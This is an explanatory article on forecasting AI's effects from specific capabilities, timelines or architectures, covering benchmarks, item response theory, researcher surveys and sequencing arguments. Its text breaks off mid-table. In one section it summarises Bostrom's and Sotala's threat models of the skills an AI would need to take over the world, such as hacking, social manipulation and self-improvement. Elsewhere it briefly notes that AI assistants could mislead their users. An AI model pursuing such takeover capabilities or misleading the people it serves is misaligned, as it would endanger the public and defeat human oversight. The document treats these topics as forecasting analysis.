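# Forecasting AI's effects from specific capabilities, timelines or architectures

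## What are the three ways to forecast AI's effects?

A forecast of AI's effects is an estimate of what AI systems will change in the world, for example in employment, medicine or computer security, and when. Forecasters make these estimates in three ways. Some start with specific capabilities, meaning what AI systems will be able to do and how well. Others start with AI progress as a whole. They take a date by which AI should reach some general level, or a measured trend, and work out what would follow. A third group starts with the technical design of the systems and reasons about what it can and cannot achieve.

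### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when people prompt it well and equip it with suitable tools, such as finding flaws in software or proving theorems. A capability is stronger when the system can do harder tasks and do them more reliably. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes both ideas in its definition of capabilities, as the tasks that something can perform "and how competently it can perform them". Separating the two helps with forecasting, because a system can have a capability for years before the capability is strong enough to change anything.

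Reliability belongs in the definition because two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how useful they are. Suppose two AI systems each handle nine in ten customer requests correctly. One always fails on disputed refunds, so the company sends those to a person. The other fails on a random tenth of requests, and because nobody knows which tenth, it isn't much use without supervision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models for differences of this kind, such as whether a model succeeds every time on a task it has solved once. They found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

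A system's capability profile describes what it can do and how well it does each thing. Current profiles are uneven, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged". The same system excels on difficult tests but fails at some basic tasks.

Researchers commonly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a paper on training AI agents (systems that take actions with little supervision), includes τ²-bench among its benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a program plays a customer of a telecoms company, a shop or an airline, and the AI system plays the service representative. They talk for at most 30 turns, while the AI system uses software tools to look up accounts, manage orders and check company policy. Its score is the share of conversations that end with the customer's request fully met. Such scores are evidence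 about a capability, but they often overstate how well a system will do real work, because tests before release leave out much of that work's complexity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test performance and real-world performance the "evaluation gap".

An architecture is the technical design of an AI system. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The transformer adds an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the input most relevant to interpreting the rest.

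A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some general level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. People tend to quote only the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI. Remarks by company leaders are less precise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025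 he had shortened that to three to five years. His estimate is not a full timeline forecast because it gives a range of dates without probabilities.

Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured trend into the future, such as a trend in the computing power that developers use to train models or in an overall score. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe it as the most common statistical forecasting technique, and their best example of its success comes from chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. The line passed the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

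### From a capability to a changed society

Forecasts that appear to conflict often concern different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **A capability exists** once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it and possibly without anyone being able to prove it in a laboratory test.
- **Deployment** comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability.
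- **Society changes** when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast its consequences. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because firms need time to buy and test systems and reorganise work around them. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from first existence into widespread use, was slow for electricity in American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may or may not spread much faster. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay, because software spreads over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and very capable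 systems might help with their own introduction.

Sorting forecasts by stage explains some of the disagreement between them, but a good deal remains. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is presumably deployment, since employers also have to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues also list the gap as a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of the question, and we can't tell from the two medians alone how many of the 69 years come from each cause. They also find that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

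### One question, three starting points

One question narrow enough to settle later is whether AI will do most routine customer-support work by 2030. "Most" here means that AI resolves more than half of routine requests, such as order changes and billing questions, without a person stepping in.

One way to forecast whether AI will be able to handle customer support by 2030 is to start from overall progress. A forecaster with a timeline begins with the chance of general AI by 2030. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a blog post from about the end of 2025, gives a 30% chance that within five years AI will be better than more than 90% of humans at more than 90% of tasks. Such a system could surely handle a billing question, so that 30% counts towards a yes. The other 70% includes futures in which AI is nowhere near general but still good enough for customer support, and a timeline for general AI doesn't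 help estimate how likely those are. Extrapolating an overall score helps a little more, because the score will have a value in 2030 whether or not AI is general by then, but the forecaster still has to work out what a system with that score could do at a help desk.

**Starting from the architecture** means asking whether the design suits the work. Chat support involves reading text and writing text or software commands, which transformer language models already do, so nothing in the design obviously rules it out. A sceptic might cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who argues, according to Sarma and colleagues, that current types of language model lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. If LeCun is right, one would expect AI to fail on strange cases first and on routine requests last. Either way, the argument is about whether AI can ever do the work, and it helps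 little in forecasting what AI will do by 2030.

**Starting from capabilities.** This forecaster breaks the job into the capabilities it requires. A support agent has to understand what the customer wants, find the right records and carry out the right operation, all within the company's rules. Following the rules may be the hard part. *Beyond IVR* (2026), which introduces another customer-support benchmark, names adherence to policies and procedures as a core challenge in live deployments, and one that existing benchmarks neglect because they measure only whether the agent reached the goal. For example, an agent could satisfy a customer by granting a refund but break policy by skipping the required identity check. The forecaster then sets a capability threshold, a stated level at which the effect becomes plausible, such as resolving 95% of routine requests without breaking policy. Finally,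 the forecaster estimates when systems will pass that threshold. This is harder if the capability is emergent, meaning that it appears without being predictable from earlier scores.

Even with a good estimate of that date, we wouldn't know what companies will do. In *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration*, Knight (2026) reports for the trade press that AI is already widespread in customer service, but that few firms have connected their systems, data and workflows well enough for it to resolve requests fully. This is an industry account that draws on a vendor, so it is only weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show how a company can have the technology without the effect.

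Two forecasts about customer service show why the effect needs careful wording. Gartner (2025), an analyst firm, predicted in March that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help. The 80% is a share of issues, not a probability. In September, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service. The predictions are compatible because a company can hand four in five common issues to AI and keep people for everything else. They concern different effects of much the same capability, and each effect needs its own estimate.

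### The capability approach as a sum

*AI Capabilities Forecasts* describes forecasting AI outcomes as at least two linked predictions, one of how powerful the systems will be and one of what will probably happen given that power. Probability theory has an exact form for this, the law of total probability:

P(effect) = P(capability) × P(effect | capability) + P(no capability) × P(effect | no capability)

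The vertical bar means "given". P(effect | capability) is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of the effect assuming the capability has arrived.

Here is the sum for customer support, with numbers invented purely for illustration. Say there is a 0.7 chance that AI passes the threshold by 2030. If it does, the chance that AI is also doing most routine support by then is 0.3, since many firms will be slow. If it does not, the chance is 0.05. Then:

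0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.21 + 0.015 = 0.225

So the forecast is a little under one in four. The last term is small but worth keeping. Companies sometimes use weak systems because they are cheap, and accept the complaints.

The sum has two separate unknowns, when the capability arrives and what follows from it. An AI researcher may know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the second. With these invented numbers, the second matters more. Raising the chance of the capability from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the answer by 2.5 percentage points, to 0.25, while raising the conditional forecast from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts it by 7 points, to 0.295. Even if the capability were certain to arrive, the probability of the effect would be only 0.3. Other numbers could reverse the balance, so it is worth doing this arithmetic before deciding which unknown to study.

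The unknowns are not independent. If a capability arrives in 2027, companies have three years to adopt it before 2030, but if it arrives in late 2029, they have almost no time. The invented 0.7 chance of arrival can be split into a 0.4 chance of early arrival and a 0.3 chance of late arrival. If the effect has a 0.45 chance after early arrival and a 0.1 chance after late arrival, its overall chance is 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21, the same as before. The original conditional forecast of 0.3 was an average over arrival dates. A forecaster who comes to expect the capability sooner should therefore raise the conditional forecast as well as the chance of arrival, because revising only the chance of arrival would understate the change.

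Both probabilities also depend on the choice of threshold. A stricter threshold, say 99% of requests instead of 95%, makes the capability less likely to arrive in time, but makes the effect more likely once it has. Neither probability means much unless the forecaster states the threshold.

### How the approaches mix

In practice, few forecasts use only one approach. For example, a forecaster can replace the narrow capability in the formula with "AGI by 2030". This makes the condition vaguer and, for a question like customer support, leaves a large and poorly understood "no capability" branch.

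A timeline can also be a date for one capability. The forecasting group AI Futures forecasts the date of what it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028. This date is only for coding, and a model that could replace every programmer might still be poor at other work.

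Trends can be just as narrow. The chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extrapolated measured a single skill. The trend that forecasters now cite most readily as a gauge of AI in general, the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, also largely measures one skill. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR built the measure on software tasks, so extending the trend gives a forecast about software work. A broader forecast needs an argument that other kinds of work will follow.

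The public usually hears views about architecture as predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the spread in AGI timelines to one dispute about whether current architectures will be enough with more computing power and incremental improvements. People who think so tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it will take targeted changes to the design expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning itself will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

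## Why forecast from specific capabilities instead of a date for general AI?

The simplest reason to forecast from specific capabilities is that AI can have very large effects before it is general. A system that could break into most of the world's computers would have major effects even if it were hopeless at teaching children or running a shop, and people could not predict its arrival from a date for AGI. Several writers made versions of this argument between 2014 and 2021. Most were thinking about catastrophes, but the reasoning applies equally to medicine or employment.

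### Large effects without general AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about AI that far surpasses people in general ability, but one chapter divides that ability into separate skills. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's online summary of the chapter, lists six that would help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom thought that AI systems might have very different mixes of skills, and that a system could use one strong skill to gain others. A system good at AI research, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked.

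In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argues that superintelligence is worrying because, by assumption, it would have the abilities needed for a takeover. A system with those abilities should therefore be just as worrying, even if it were fairly stupid in other ways. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The book chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that they could emerge at any point between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence. Some critics dismiss the whole worry because intelligence has many dimensions. Sotala replies that an AI system only has to be very good at the dangerous ones.

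Sotala also asked how strong a crucial capability must be before it is dangerous, a question that AI companies now try to answer with the capability thresholds in their safety policies. The level isn't fixed. For example, the skill in biological attack needed to threaten the world depends on the strength of the world's biological defences. Sometimes ordinary skill is enough, because anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being unusually clever.

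The political scientist Allan Dafoe, at the University of Oxford, set out the fullest early programme for studying capabilities one by one in *AI Governance* (2018). He defined transformative AI as advanced AI, general or not, that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out which transformative capabilities could emerge, in what order, and how each would affect relations between states, including whether it would favour attackers or defenders and whether it would reward whoever used it first. The order could matter a lot. For example, Dafoe asked how likely the world is to get AI that gives wise advice before it gets AI that can win a war with a single cyberattack.

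People usually imagine AGI arriving in a world much like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. To correct for this, *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo 2020), published by the research group AI Impacts, lists dozens of developments that might come first. Some are AI capabilities, such as tools that predict elections or research results, tools that change people's minds, and powerful theorem provers. Others, like a global economic collapse, have nothing directly to do with AI. Kokotajlo called the list a speculative brainstorm and his probabilities "non-expert, hasty guesses", so it is best used as a checklist for finding weaknesses in plans for AGI, such as a plan that would fail if persuasion tools arrived first.

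Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of AI safety research, wanted to forecast the arrival of AI that would bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he avoided the term AGI because of its "unnecessary baggage" and instead described a system, or a collection of systems, that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA might be one model or a thousand specialised ones, and might be bad at everything outside research. Karnofsky sketched how present-day machine learning might produce it, but any design that could automate those activities would count.

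Karnofsky wrote that the year transformative AI arrives was probably the single number he would most value having a good estimate for, and he used PASTA to make the question clearer. A capability forecast can therefore also be a timeline, if it gives a date for a specific capability. Even PASTA is a fairly loose target, though, because its definition doesn't specify how much faster science must go, and a 20% speed-up would lead to a very different world than a hundredfold one.

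Bostrom and Sotala argue that narrow but powerful systems could come before general ones, and Dafoe and Kokotajlo argue that this possibility is worth preparing for, but none of this shows that it will happen.

### The trouble with a vague target

A second argument is that "general AI" is too unclear a target for people to forecast consistently. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

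The survey's wording suggests that slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, though some respondents may have ignored it. An occupation counted as automatable once machines *could* do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone had bought them. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment, but the survey did not ask about delays in adoption.

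Even setting adoption aside, the answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or come very close to it. Full automation should then come at most a little later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the researchers put it 69 years later. Answers to the same two questions were 75 years apart in 2016 and 104 years apart in 2022.

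Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only people given the task question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before answering the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Perhaps picturing a job that is especially hard to automate makes the automation of all jobs seem further away. If so, many respondents did not have a settled view about general AI, and their answers depended on what they had just been thinking about.

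This favours narrower targets somewhat. A well-defined target removes confusion over what people are forecasting, but the same survey shows that it doesn't make them consistent about probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year at which it would reach a given probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Asking for a probability by a fixed year gave systematically later dates, and Grace and colleagues used both formats for all their milestones, including concrete ones like folding laundry.

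Dafoe holds that a good forecasting target should be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer the question without asking for clarification, a test borrowed from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Will AI be generally intelligent by 2035?" fails this test, but one of the survey's tasks, building a payment-processing website from scratch, comes much closer to passing. Grace and colleagues also defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

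A target is also more useful to forecast if it has a reasonable chance of being reached soon. Forecasters learn most from events with a probability near 50%, and very little when a series of 1% events fail to happen. AGI will arrive at most once, perhaps decades from now, whereas forecasters can check their predictions about narrow targets every year and learn whether their methods work.

The requirement that narrow targets find hardest is accuracy as a sign of something important. If E is the event that matters and Y is the target, Dafoe wants both of these to be close to 1:

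P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E)

Systems should reach the target if the important event happens and miss it otherwise. In the customer-support example, E could be "AI can handle most routine support" and Y could be "a model scores 95% on a support benchmark". If developers can tune a model to the benchmark, they will reach Y without E, and the second probability falls. Forecasters therefore face a trade-off between AGI, which would certainly matter but whose arrival nobody can date exactly, and a benchmark score, which is easy to check but may mean little. The capability approach is an improvement only if they can find targets that are easier to check than AGI and more meaningful than a benchmark score.

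### Why the order of changes matters

A date for AGI also leaves out what happens on the way there, which can change what people should do now. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that once AI is better than every human expert, its owners can copy it into billions of artificial workers. The resulting economic disruption could break the institutions needed to manage superintelligence later. The commentary gives little evidence that the disruption would be that large, and AI that beats every expert is already close to general. But the general argument doesn't depend on this example, because the order of two changes matters whenever the first damages or improves our ability to cope with the second.

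*The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025), from the research group Forethought, develops this into a full argument and compares three hypothetical paths. The example of a foundation deciding what to fund this year helps show how the paths differ.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve themselves very quickly, with each generation speeding up the development of the next. Superintelligent systems then arrive while governments and institutions are still much as they are today. In that case, the foundation should prepare to automate safety research so that it can keep up when the explosion begins, and perhaps work on agreements to slow development during the critical months. It can leave most other problems until later, when superintelligent AI could help with them.

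On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI takes on increasingly large tasks across many industries, and the explosion comes later. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Some become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs. By the time AGI is possible, AI is a major political issue and different groups may be in power. Plans that need strong political will become more realistic, even if they might look naive today. But governments may have fallen behind private companies, so the foundation should also prepare for that, for instance by developing legal frameworks for AI agents and working to keep a balance of power.

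In the last path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does much else. It becomes part of search, social platforms and the advice that officials receive. If this goes well, decision-makers understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and large-scale cooperation becomes feasible. The foundation could then prepare ambitious international plans that would be hopeless with present institutions. But AI assistants could also mislead the people who use them, so the foundation should also fund ways to measure which tools are trustworthy, and should be wary of plans that rely on today's decision-making processes.

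The three lists of priorities overlap, but a foundation would spend its money differently depending on which one it followed. It couldn't choose between them using a median date for AGI, because all three paths could reach AGI in, say, 2032.

Forethought gives further reasons to work on the early changes. Only people alive before the first change can prepare for it, while later generations can deal with later ones. Near events are also easier to predict, and AI systems may eventually do so much of the work on later problems that today's contribution makes little difference. Forethought accepts that work on some later problems needs to start early. Funders may also be able to change the order, for example by trying to get coordination tools built sooner if those would make everything afterwards safer.

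Whether anyone can predict the order in which capabilities will arrive is a separate question with its own evidence. The newsletter edition of Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* contains a warning, quoting a 1991 paper in favour of publishing through hypertext, the linked pages that later made up the web. Even these enthusiasts thought it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books have. They were right that the technology was promising but badly underestimated how far it would spread. A forecaster who correctly picks the next important capability could make the same mistake.

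### What if everything arrives at once?

This approach assumes that AI capabilities will arrive in an order worth knowing. Dafoe, who proposed the research on sequences, raised an objection at the start of his own agenda. If AI progress is both sudden and broad, most transformative capabilities will arrive at about the same time, and much of the work on kinds and sequences of AI will have been unproductive because there will be no time between changes to use the knowledge.

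Dafoe lists several ways this could happen. One is that many important tasks may depend on a shared underlying capability. Deep learning brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, which had seemed quite separate. A better method for learning new tasks from a few examples might do the same on a larger scale. Dafoe reports that many thinkers find such a core faculty plausible. In their view, a machine with only a four-year-old's general intelligence could combine it with a computer's speed and memory and quickly master one field after another.

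Progress could also jump when researchers remove **a bottleneck**. Powered flight seems to have had to wait for good enough engines, whatever people knew about wings. Dafoe expresses the idea with a simple function in which progress depends on three inputs and is only as good as the weakest:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose progress depends on the quality of algorithms, computing power and data. If computing power and data are both at 1 but algorithms are at 0, progress is 0. When someone raises algorithms to 1, progress jumps from 0 to 1 at once. A chart of performance would have stayed flat through the years when computing power and data were building up. Dafoe calls such a stored-up input an "overhang".

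Another mechanism is **AI improving AI**, the feedback loop behind the silent intelligence explosion. Dafoe adds two economic mechanisms. Investment in AI research could rise very steeply, and if a capability is expensive to develop but cheap to run, its owner could deploy thousands of copies as soon as the first one works.

The objection requires progress to be broad as well as sudden, and some of these mechanisms support it better than others. Cheap copies spread one capability quickly but don't create others. Removing a bottleneck may affect only one field, as when a large new dataset for one task produces a jump on that task. More investment speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change the order in which capabilities arrive. A shared underlying capability and AI improving AI are therefore the two mechanisms most likely to make work on that order pointless.

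The main reply is that technology doesn't usually develop this way. Dafoe notes that progress in AI, as in technology generally, tends to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven, and that if this continues, some transformative capabilities should arrive far before others. Forethought similarly argues that large jumps were rare in past technologies, and adds that today's systems already seem close to the kind that could drive important changes. This track record deserves weight, but it can't rule out an exception, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI is exceptional because it can do research on itself.

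The unevenness of AI's abilities is more direct evidence. In 2018 Dafoe compared AI systems to savants, because they could beat any human at some games but failed badly at others and could not answer simple common-sense questions. Language models have since learned to answer many such questions, but the best systems are still uneven. One general-purpose model can now translate, write software and deal with customers, as we would expect if these abilities shared an underlying capability. But the model is much better at some of these tasks than at others, and since the effects depend on how well it does each task, they can still arrive years apart.

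Dafoe gives three conditions under which AGI is the more useful thing to forecast. Its capabilities must come as a bundle, it must have transformative effects, and it must arrive early compared with other transformative capabilities. He finds transformative effects plausible but doubts the other two conditions. General reasoning might come in several varieties, with AI superhuman at some and poor at others. AGI might also be much harder to build than AI that is superhuman at surveillance or hacking.

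Forethought considers one more reason to concentrate on the sudden path even if it is unlikely. Each hour of work might count for more, because few other people would be prepared and the stakes would be extreme. Forethought replies that the other paths also offer extra influence, and that the measures people propose for the sudden path often seem underwhelming. In the newsletter edition, it calls this a subjective judgement. This reply is the weakest part of Forethought's case, because a 10% chance of a catastrophe can justify much more than 10% of the effort.

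New evidence about AI's role in AI research could change this assessment. Leading laboratories in 2026 use AI in their own research and development, so the feedback loop is no longer purely hypothetical. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They suggest that long timelines would need revising if AI came to substantially automate more than 50% of that research.

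A simple calculation shows why such a figure is hard to interpret. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work on a research project in almost no time, and that people do the rest, one step after another, at their old speed. The project then takes 1 − *s* of its former time, so the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*):

| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
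| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The upper rows support the view that progress will be gradual. AI can do most of the work in a laboratory while research goes only a few times faster, because the remaining human steps limit the overall speed. Waiting for experiments to run would reduce the gain further. The last row supports the opposing view, because going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on research speed tenfold. A steady rise in automation could therefore produce a sudden acceleration near the end. Extensive use of AI in research today is compatible with both views.

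The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were also divided. The median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to that argument, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance given for a dramatic acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%. Since both questions assume that machines can already do every task, the answers are weak evidence about whether the capabilities before that point will come one at a time or together.

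Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies themselves. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to measure how far AI has automated their research, and that outsiders' estimates would be much less reliable. But they also think competition may make the companies reluctant to share their results.

The objection is strong enough that nobody should put all their effort into studying sequences. But it does little to justify forecasting only a date for AGI. An intelligence explosion would begin when AI became good enough at one kind of work, AI research, which is why Bostrom's list included a system's ability to improve its own intelligence. Someone who expects sudden and broad progress should want to know how good AI is at each part of that work, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and which parts still need a person.

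## How is the strength of a capability measured?

On most benchmarks, a model gets 1 mark for each correct result and 0 for anything else. The score is the average, so a model that solves 80 tasks out of 100 scores 80%.

A model's test score depends on the tasks as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that nobody can tell from that figure whether R1 will solve a particular AIME question, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The figure is also a poor guide to R1's scores on other mathematics tests. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one.

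Test designers can also change a score without changing the skill they are testing. Suppose a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time. If each task contains ten additions, and the model earns a mark only when all ten are right, it will score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Multiple choice raises scores because models can guess. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%. So a score of 70% on one test can reflect less ability than a score of 50% on another.

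### Separating the model from the test

Designers of exams for people have the same problem, and many of them use item response theory. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out for language models that mark students' answers:

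P(success) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

Take two invented models, A with an ability of 1 and B with an ability of 3, and three tasks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4:

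| | Easy task (0) | Medium task (2) | Hard task (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 27% | 5% | 35% |
| Model B (ability 3) | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |

Model A would score 73% on a test of easy tasks, and model B, which is much stronger, would score the same on a test of medium tasks. Differences between scores are just as hard to interpret. B is always two units ahead of A on the ability scale, but its lead in score is 22 percentage points on the easy task, 46 on the medium one and 22 on the hard one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the opposite. The ability scale removes some of this distortion, but its units are statistical. One extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which may matter a great deal in one job and hardly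 at all in another.

Researchers don't know the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties beforehand, so they run many models on the same questions, record which answers were right, and use a computer to find the values of both that best fit the results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) does this with language models instead of human examinees. More flexible versions also estimate each question's "discrimination", meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The research group Epoch AI fits similar curves to whole benchmarks to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability.

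The method needs many test-takers. Distinct AI models number only in the tens or hundreds, far fewer than the candidates in large exams for people, so estimates of difficulty can be much less precise, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The method also calculates its scale from a particular set of models and questions, so the scale can shift when researchers add new ones. This second weakness matters more for forecasting, because a capability threshold set for 2030 must still represent the same level of capability then. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' work, also makes this criticism of the Epoch index.

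### Scales that keep their meaning

One way to get such a level is to describe it in words before testing anything. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much of it there is, and the second of these is close to what METR's time horizon measures. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and examples for every level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

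A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers ran 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the result, they count only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. A model's score doesn't change when someone releases a better model.

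These profiles can also predict success on particular tasks. If a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too weak. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model on the demand ratings and evaluated it using AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task the model passed than to one it failed. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

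| What the predictor had to deal with | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks it had never seen | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks it had never seen | 0.75 |

Forecasting from a model's average accuracy would score only 0.5, since it gives the same forecast for every question, so the demand ratings do add information. The bottom row is the closest to a forecaster's situation, because future work won't look much like existing benchmarks. In that row, the forecasts were less accurate mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Even the hardest questions were not hard enough to show where the best models stop succeeding, and the ADeLe Team has since asked other researchers to help build a newer version for much stronger systems.

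The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on expert judgement instead. Its AI Capability Indicators (2025) consist of nine scales with five levels each, from problems AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything people can do in that area (level 5). The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024:

- **Level 3:** language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory.
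- **Level 2:** social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence.

To be rated at a level, a system must show most aspects of that level consistently and reliably. The experts kept problem solving at level 2 because language models, including an early version of o1, met some of the requirements for level 3 but were too brittle. After two years of rapid progress, that rating is a poor guide to current systems, and the OECD team has made updating the indicators a priority for 2026. The levels are also very broad, with only five steps between trivial tasks and full human ability, so a model could improve enough to change an industry without moving up a level.

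*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's strength in each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. This is still only a plan, as the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

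Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did rate real systems. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult, and take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of human mental abilities. Each is worth up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
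| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
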